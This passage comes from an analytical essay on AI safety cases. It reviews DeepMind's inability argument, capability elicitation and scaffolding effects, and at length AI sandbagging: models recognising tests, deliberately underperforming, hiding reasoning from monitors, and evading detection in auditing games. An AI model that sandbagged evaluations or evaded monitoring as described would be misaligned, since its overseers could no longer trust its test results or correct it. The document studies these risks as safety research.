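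That claim depends on oversight, because a model needs stealth only if people are watching and would step in. DeepMind presented its argument as an inability argument, but in the terms used here it is partly a control argument. Some of the reviewers also noticed this confusion. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. Barrett and colleagues think DeepMind made the claim this broad deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was hiding anything.

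The argument can then be no stronger than the oversight, and Barrett and colleagues complain that DeepMind did not describe that oversight in detail. DeepMind said that its argument applied to "internal deployment" but did not say which teams would use the model, who would check its work or who could stop it. It was also unclear whether "internal" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

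DeepMind gave several reasons the comparison with employees might fail. A model may act too quickly for people to follow, or have many more opportunities to cause harm than one employee has. It may be so good at programming or computer security that its reviewers don't understand what it has done. Companies may also supervise AI systems less closely than they supervise people, either to save money or because the systems write more code than anyone can check. In each case, the model would need less stealth. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

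### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with John Rushby. It aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers first read DeepMind's argument separately and noted their concerns, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its logic and evidence, built their own model of how the AI system might operate, and looked for ways it could cause harm. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

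The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They judged the argument by the standards of a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms seem a little harsh, such as the complaint that it lacked a formal record of hazards. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually open about its reasoning and its possible weaknesses.

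The assessors judged the evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They used grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers, which they thought would be highly subjective. Failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if a model with that ability would often fail too.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. On situational awareness, they also found moderate support for the claim about the specific behaviours that DeepMind tested and weak support for the claim about basic situational awareness in deployment.

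The lower grades are easy to understand, because the reviewers thought only two of DeepMind's five stealth tests gave meaningful support to its claim. Those two tested whether the model could hide evidence of its actions and whether it could avoid detection by a monitor. A third required long-term strategy, so a model might fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The reviewers thought the other two counted weakly against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, models influenced people's decisions undetected between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. DeepMind had also compared the model with only a few people, and warned readers to treat those comparisons with caution.

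The evidence on situational awareness was narrower still. Nine of the eleven tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Each took place mostly within a single session, whereas a model in use might learn about its situation gradually from stored memories or documents people give it, even if it could not work out where it was running on its own. Barrett and colleagues divided a realistic deployment into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model at the centre.

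The reviewers turned their main objections into three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. The reviewers did not use any of them to argue that severe harm will occur.

The reviewers' first objection is that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. They say the tests were too narrow, focused on the model in isolation, and lacked evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose. They add that developers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can do by observing a system's behaviour alone. That standard is far stricter than the 0.1 per cent threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. This last point also reflects Bloomfield's long-standing view that opaque AI systems can't be made trustworthy enough, so readers who don't share that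 view may find it less persuasive than the specific problems with the tests.

The second counter-case is that human oversight may fail. Many copies of a model may make the same mistake at once, and the people who check its work may become tired, hurried or too trusting. Most of this extends doubts DeepMind had already raised. The reviewers also point out that AI systems may help write the software that later monitors AI systems, in which case the oversight would not be independent of the systems it oversees.

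In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that no test of a product is enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. For example, a developer that keeps updating a model needs to control those changes, or its test results may not apply to the version people are using. It also needs someone with the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. This point seems right and applies to any safety argument that relies on tests, but it doesn't help decide whether severe harm requires stealth.

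Barrett and colleagues also object that DeepMind treated it as enough to show that the model lacked one of the two abilities. They recommend showing that it lacks both, because a model with only one could still cause harm. For instance, a model without stealth could act openly if the people around it supported what it was doing. But if that is true, stealth isn't necessary for severe harm, and showing that the model lacks both abilities would not repair the argument. Testing for both would still be a useful precaution in case one set of tests was wrong, though much less useful if the same mistake affected both sets.

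### Whether accidents show that stealth is unnecessary

The reviewers' most direct challenge to the stealth requirement comes from two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody at either company needed to hide anything to cause this harm. According to Barrett and colleagues, the harm depended on access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls.

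One of DeepMind's premises was that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage disproves that premise as written if the outage counts as severe. It does under the definition the reviewers adopted, which includes losses above $1 billion. The Knight Capital case does not, because its losses were less than half that amount. It is doubtful whether either case meets DeepMind's stricter definition.

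DeepMind could reply that its argument was about deliberate harm and that these were mistakes, which Shah and colleagues treat separately. That is a fair defense of the reasoning but not of the headline claim, because a misaligned model can also make mistakes, and a lack of stealth would not stop it from sending out a faulty update.

It is less clear what the accidents imply about a model that *wants* to cause harm. A disastrous change can get through when nobody is trying to conceal it, but that doesn't mean a saboteur would succeed easily, because accidents come from a very large number of changes and we only hear about the few that go badly wrong. Suppose a company's checks stop 999 out of every 1,000 disastrous changes. With enough engineers making enough mistakes, one will eventually get through. A saboteur would have a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and would need about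 700 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Colleagues would presumably become suspicious long before then.

They might not, however, if each failed attempt looked like an honest mistake. People and AI systems often make programming errors, so a model may not need exceptional stealth to pass off sabotage as a bug. Unlike someone making a mistake, a saboteur can also choose changes that the checks are likely to miss. The accidents therefore give us some reason to doubt that a model would need to match the best humans at stealth, though they don't show that it would need no stealth.

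Whether a model needs stealth also depends on the kind of harm. Both accidents were obvious almost immediately, so people could respond. Being noticed that quickly might not stop a model from causing a single huge outage. But DeepMind was mainly concerned about sabotage of code, research and decisions. It is much more plausible that this requires stealth, since a model might have to go unnoticed for months.

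Barrett and colleagues mention a more relevant case only in passing. The French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros in 2008 after one of its traders hid unauthorised positions from it. He acted deliberately and covertly under ordinary oversight, and the reviewers don't believe he needed the stealth of the most skilled humans. One could dispute that, and a bank's trading loss is far less serious than significant harm to humanity. But a careful study of deliberate insiders, including how skilled they were and how often their employers caught them in time, would test DeepMind's premise much better than accidents do. DeepMind had not provided such a study either. It listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

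### How long an inability argument lasts

DeepMind limited its conclusion to the models it had tested and their immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that it did not tie this period to anything measurable, such as a test score that would invalidate the argument. This is a particular problem because developers are trying to build many of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold. An assistant is more useful if it understands its situation, plans creatively and can work out what other people believe, but these skills could also help it deceive them.

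Testing each new model may not be enough either. The reviewers describe how one model could weaken a company's safety systems during routine work, without causing severe harm itself, and how a more capable successor could then exploit the weakness. Testers might correctly judge the first model incapable of causing a catastrophe, then test the second on the false assumption that the safeguards still work as intended.

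Shah and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in April 2025 that arguing from a model's inability to do harm was appropriate for the models of the time but "may stop applying soon". By 2026, developers were reporting that some models had crossed their thresholds for dangerous abilities.

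## Whether tests show all that a model can do

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test directly gives only a lower limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model fails a task, researchers have no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have changed the result.

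Even a model that hides nothing and tries its best can fall well short of what it could do with better support. Balesni and colleagues therefore require either elicitation that brings out nearly all the model can do, or a way to extrapolate from the test result to the model's full ability.

### How evaluators bring out more ability

Evaluators usually begin by adjusting the prompts and tools they give the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffolding that suits it and fix whatever causes spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check afterwards whether it had enough computation to finish.

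Better scaffolding can greatly improve a model's test results. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that could exploit 5 per cent of one class of software flaws in the original version of a security test. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. Davidson and colleagues studied such improvements in 2023, though on models that are now long out of date.

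Evaluators can also allow more computation per attempt, so that the model can reason for longer, run more commands and recover from mistakes, or they can allow more attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts do not, and it is the main proposed remedy for models that deliberately underperform on tests. But evaluators can only train a model on examples they have. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody could use fine-tuning to test whether a model can find a type of security flaw that people have not discovered.

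Finally, evaluators can test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal counts as a failure in most tests, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A misaligned model would presumably not refuse to carry out its own plan.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. It shows how much the supporting software can affect a model's score, though it does not test a dangerous ability. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. Each was the best score from several settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting,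 the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

With the standard software, the model, Astra, kept only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The other version also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and summarised the history when it grew long.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that test settings lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again. The other removed its oldest moves from view once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect.

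The same Astra model produced both scores, so the difference of 37 percentage points reflects how it was tested, not an improvement in the model. Measuring progress between models requires testing them with the same software. With the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent.

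ARC Prize reasonably uses its standard software to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But a developer making an inability argument needs the higher score, because the model's users will have the better software. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a danger threshold of 80 per cent, a developer with only the standard result would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000 and the one that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, so a lack of money does not explain the lower score.

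### What more computation reveals

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of computation more systematically. They gave six models much higher limits on tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. They summarised each model's history when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual limit. Where the usual limit varies, it gives the highest.

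| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
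| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. Results on cyber security are more directly relevant to safety. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also examined the institute's earlier results for ten models on 71 security exercises. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost only about $10, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeated runs.

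The effect looks even larger when measured by task length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a security task the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier given the length of the longest task in this set as 12 hours, but the increase is clear. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

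Extra computation does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger computation budgets raised success on a set of offensive security tasks but brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive ones. AISI suggests that models gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running code, and a model can often check whether an attack on a computer system has worked. Newer models also tend to gain more from large budgets, so a limit high enough for one model may be too low for its successor.

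These studies could overstate what a model can do in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted most tasks as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. Someone with ten untested designs for a weapon would not be told which ones work. When setting an upper limit, though, overstating an ability is safer than understating it. McFadyen and colleagues may also have understated what models can do, because they used only one simple kind of scaffolding. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

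### When the tests are too easy

Even with perfect elicitation, a developer can't base an inability argument on a model's failures if the tasks are so easy that there are hardly any. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. AISI had a similar problem, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its main set of security exercises.

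The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the method of analysis. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish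 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best models, including Astra, at about a working week.

Harder tasks again give developers some failures to point to. However, people have to grade the open-ended tasks, which is slower and more subjective than an automatic check. It is also unclear how much harm requires the kind of judgement these tasks test. A model that is bad at choosing research questions might still be very good at breaking into computers.

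### Safety margins

The margin of safety between the measured result and the danger threshold has to cover both the ability that tests miss and any progress before the next test. One simple way to calculate the lowest acceptable threshold is

measured ability × allowance for better elicitation × 2^(months until the next test ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose a developer measures a task length of 4 hours and multiplies it by 1.5 to allow for better elicitation, which gives 6 hours. If the next test is six months away and task length doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5) before then, to about 17 hours. The inability argument then works only if a model needs to manage tasks longer than 17 hours to cause the unacceptable outcome.

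The 17-hour estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. AISI's estimate rose sevenfold with more computation alone. If the developer's test had underestimated the model by the same factor, the 17 hours would become about 79. Testing every two months instead of every six would reduce the 17 hours to about 8.5.

Progress might also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a report in which METR found that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR considered this figure very uncertain and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If ability in the example doubled every two months instead of every four, the developer would need a threshold above 48 hours.

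(A finished model does not double its own ability every four months, of course. The growth factor mostly represents new versions that the developer starts using before the next test. A developer who tests every version before anyone uses it could choose a smaller factor, but would still have to allow for better scaffolding.)

A time horizon also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore do one dangerous task reliably even if its average suggested a comfortable margin. Developers need to apply the margin to the abilities that a particular harm route requires, which an overall average may predict poorly.

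Barnett and Thiergart make the more basic objection that a margin gives warning only if weaker versions of a dangerous ability appear well before the ability itself. Both might appear at once, for example because one improvement in elicitation produces them, and then even frequent tests would give no warning. A test after training might also come too late, because a misaligned model could already have caused harm.

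### When to stop looking

Elicitation takes time and money, so evaluators have to stop at some point, and a natural one is when more effort no longer improves the results. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether raising a model's token limit eventually stops helping it solve harder tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives some reason to expect this. It finds that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined.

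But results may level off with one way of using the model and still improve with another. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no benefit from raising the token limit. Yet when they split the same total budget across ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer was 78 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single long attempt. Before relying on a plateau, evaluators should at least check that it remains when they change the scaffolding, the number of attempts and the training.

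AISI's partner Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should fall at first as the budget rises, then rise again once most of the extra money goes to hopeless attempts. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an attacker on a budget would do. It is less suitable for a catastrophe, where a single success may be enough and a misaligned model might be using somebody else's computers.

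For misuse, evaluators can aim to get more out of the model than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because developers can fine-tune the model and test versions without refusal training, whereas attackers cannot if the weights stay secure. They doubt that current tests achieve it. For misalignment, evaluators have no such standard, because the model might use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. ARC Prize saw a mild version of this when it let Astra run its own code and the model wrote planners and search programs for individual games, in effect improving its own scaffolding. Still, a misaligned model would need time and computing power to discover everything it could do.

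No finite amount of testing can prove that a model can do no more than it has shown. Barnett and Thiergart rightly conclude that more thorough tests cannot solve this problem as long as evaluators judge ability only from behaviour. But a safety case only has to show that harm is unlikely. Engineers also rely on a finite number of tests when they decide how much weight a bridge can carry, but they understand fairly well how materials fail. Researchers have no comparable theory of what better elicitation might reveal.

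A track record could partly make up for the lack of a proven ceiling. Evaluators could compare their original estimates for many older models with the best results anyone later obtained from those models. If they did this for 100 models and never found more than a threefold improvement, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of similar models would improve by more than that. This would be useful evidence, but far from a limit of 0.1 per cent, and newer models may not be similar, since they tend to gain more from extra computation. The lack of a proven ceiling seriously weakens the inability argument for a model close to the danger threshold, but matters little for one with a very large margin of safety.

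## Whether a model may underperform on purpose

Better elicitation helps with a model that does its best, but a misaligned model may not do its best. If it understands that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead its developer to restrict, retrain or never release it, it has a reason to score badly. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for pathway-agnostic arguments. The developer assumes the worst about the model in use but trusts it to make an honest effort during testing. A model that pursued the unacceptable outcome as well as it could would also try to look harmless in the tests. (The same doubt arises about a model that plays the attacker in a test of safeguards.)

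A model can also underperform without scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, points out that a malicious developer could train a model to fail safety tests. Poor training could have the same effect by accident. For example, a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only stop it from showing that knowledge.

### What a low score is worth

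An invented example shows how much depends on sandbagging. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it has the ability to cause the outcome. A harmless model scores low on the test 95 per cent of the time. A dangerous model scores low 5 per cent of the time if it tries and 90 per cent of the time if it sandbags. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous | low score) = 0.2 × d / (0.2 × d + 0.8 × 0.95)

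where d is the chance that a dangerous model scores low.

| Assumption | d | Chance of danger after a low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous model sandbags | 5% | 1.3% |
| A tenth of dangerous models sandbag | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| All dangerous models sandbag | 90% | 19.1% |
| All dangerous models sandbag, but elicitation cuts their low scores to 10% | 10% | 2.6% |

A low score is strong evidence that a model is harmless if no dangerous model sandbags, because a harmless model is then 19 times as likely as a dangerous one to score low. If all dangerous models sandbag, that ratio falls to 1.06, and a low score is almost no evidence. Repeating the test would not help much, since a model that sandbags once will probably do so again.

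To get the chance of danger below 2 per cent without better elicitation, the developer would have to know that fewer than about 3 per cent of dangerous models sandbag. That is a claim about the goals of such models, which a pathway-agnostic argument was supposed to avoid. In the last row, the developer avoids it by assuming that every dangerous model sandbags, but then needs evidence that elicitation works that well on a model that is underperforming on purpose.

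Balesni and colleagues give three ways to argue that a model has not sandbagged a test: it cannot sandbag, monitoring would have revealed it, or the developer has taken measures that prevent it.

### Whether the model is able to sandbag

To sandbag strategically, a model has to suspect that it is facing a test, work out that a low score would serve its goals, and underperform convincingly. If it lacks any of these abilities, its low scores reflect what it can really do. Balesni and colleagues suggest showing that the model cannot reason its way to scheming, even when it is free to do so openly.

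Frontier models are already fairly good at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of AI systems in real use. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The records of real use came from public sources, so the models might do better or worse on a company's own traffic.

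Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested has already disrupted safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, researchers adjusted how strongly models registered that they were being tested, and the size and direction of the change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. According to *A Calibrated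 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers have found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that making models more aware of being tested led them to underperform more, except when they were writing code. In coding tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. This is mildly reassuring, since many tests of dangerous abilities involve code, but more capable models may manage to underperform on these tasks too.

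The models that developers most need to test may be the best at sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular score below their best. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines whether frontier models would think of underperforming during training. When the models had enough information about their training, some of them reasoned explicitly about doing so, and more often when they came across the information themselves than when the researchers put it in their instructions. The paper concludes that the models were limited mainly by their inclination to act on such plans, rather than their ability to form them. If that is right, a developer can't rely on the claim that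 these models are unable to underperform on purpose, and the claim that they are not inclined to is an alignment argument.

### Testing the ability to sandbag

Even for a weaker model, a developer who claims that it cannot sandbag has to test this, and the model might sandbag that test too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on models answering honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had checked. A model that wanted to hide its evaluation awareness could give wrong answers. Testing whether it would do so raises the same question, which could lead to an infinite regress. Balesni and colleagues accept that a developer can't assume a model is unable to sandbag when testing for one of the abilities that sandbagging requires.

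The regress would stop at a model so weak that nobody could seriously suspect it of sandbagging, such as GPT-2. Balesni and colleagues propose starting with models that developers understand and testing at regular, fairly small increases in general ability. If successive models score 20, 30 and 40 per cent on a test of a dangerous ability, a score of 25 per cent from the next one should prompt an investigation. When a new design produces a sudden jump, the developer would fill the gap by testing extra versions with more or less computation. One way to measure general ability is by the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A model can't lower this measurement by performing badly.

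This approach works only if abilities grow predictably, the developer can predict that growth accurately, and the models differ only in their size and computation. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly, which is one reason Balesni and colleagues describe the proposal as a partial remedy. Real models also differ from their predecessors in their training data and methods, so a developer would often have an innocent explanation for a disappointing score. A trend can also only reveal a shortfall larger than the normal variation between models. If models trying their best typically score within five points of the trend, a model that deliberately underperforms by four points won't stand out. Missing a shortfall that small may be acceptable when a model is far below the danger threshold, but not when it is just below.

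The method would be least useful after a large jump in ability, such as the one Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, because between one test and the next a model might become able both to underperform on purpose and to do serious harm.

### Whether anyone would notice

The second reply is that the model could sandbag, but monitoring would catch it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another AI system can check that reasoning for signs of a plan to do badly.

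This works best if a model has to plan in plain language. Balesni and colleagues think monitoring would be much harder to rely on if the model could disguise its reasoning in its outputs, and currently impossible to rely on if it could reason about scheming without writing anything down. Developers therefore have to test whether it can do either. This brings back the regress, because a model might pretend to be unable to disguise its reasoning, as Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. He considers this a potentially critical weakness in safety cases that depend on reading the model's reasoning.

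A model's responses can also be a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six open models to distinguish tests from real conversations, scoring above 70 per cent on the scale that Li and colleagues used. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to a set of test questions showed no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The questions that produced the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to draw a comment about testing. These results call for some caution, because a model may represent the difference between a test and a conversation without using it, and because the researchers told the AI system that graded the responses to choose the lower category when in doubt. Still, a monitor that looked only for mentions of the test would usually have found none.

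Evaluators could instead look for suspicious patterns in the scores. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who scores that badly almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. However, when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models did not systematically avoid the right answers, so the method failed to expose them. It also would not work on a model that underperformed but still scored at or above chance.

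### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can detect sandbagging. They divided researchers into a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless their instructions contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them or the harmless models. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be harmless.

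In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' work, try different prompts, and use probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three harmless models more than a 90 per cent chance of sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was a sandbagger.

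One of the harmless models was a copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team had expected a model of that size to be more capable, and it estimated a 95 per cent chance that the copy was sandbagging.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 from random guessing.

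These results don't give a reliable detection rate, since there were only five models and one blue team. The rules may also have made the team sound more suspicious than it was, because it could win only by giving each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent chance of sandbagging. The probes did better than the team's final answers suggest. They correctly flagged the sandbagger that the team had recommended deploying, but the team didn't trust them because they had also raised false alarms about other models.

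After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried other methods, including adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt whatever is making it underperform. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of about 9 per cent on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4 per cent on tasks where they were performing normally. Evaluators would find it hard to accuse a model of sandbagging based on so small a difference.

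Detection is sometimes easier. Jang and colleagues found that an AI monitor could reliably distinguish the sandbagging models they had trained from weaker models that were doing their best. Taylor and colleagues' blue team also did fairly well in an earlier practice game with simpler models. How easy sandbagging is to detect seems to depend heavily on how the model learned to do it, which a developer facing a real case would not know.

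### Training the model to do its best

Balesni and colleagues' third reply is to prevent sandbagging. The main proposal is to fine-tune the model on examples of correct performance in tasks like those in the test. Once it does well on those examples, it should find it very hard to pretend that it can't do similar tasks. The argument has four premises:

1. The model cannot resist the training. In theory it could manipulate the way training changes it, though this may be far beyond current models. It could also notice that it had moved from training to testing and start underperforming again.
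2. The examples come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. Examples from a model that was itself sandbagging would teach poor performance.
3. The examples suit the model's strengths. If a model is best at solving physics problems by simulation, training it only on exact mathematical solutions could make it worse.
4. The test tasks closely resemble the examples. This is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions. In a task with many steps, the model's own earlier choices may take it into situations that no example covered.

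Most of the evidence comes from password-locked models like those in the auditing games. Because the password restores a model's full performance, researchers know how much ability there is to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning such models on a small number of correct examples recovered their hidden abilities. Password-locking remains standard. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists only two widely established ways of studying sandbagging, password-locking a model and telling it to underperform.

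The auditing games gave much stronger support to this proposal than to monitoring. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on that task. Taylor and colleagues established this for one of the models only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to try it. That model had been underperforming by about 13 percentage points on a set of security exercises, and the training raised its score by about 35.

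The demonstration generally had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming. One sandbagger underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one of them usually helped with the others. The second underperformed only on the security exercises, and training it on other tasks barely changed its score on them. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not help with either model.

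The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, which made it look as if it had been sandbagging. Such gains make sandbagging harder to detect, but a developer making an inability argument needs to know only what the model can do, not why it scored lower before. The higher score is useful for that argument as long as it reflects real ability. (It did not in noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.) Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing any sandbagging through training. They still want better detection, since evidence that a model was sandbagging would be an important warning about its goals.

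### When nobody can supply the examples

Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to produce correct examples for open-ended work such as research. If evaluators can at least recognise a good result, they can use reinforcement learning instead. The model makes many attempts, evaluators score them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

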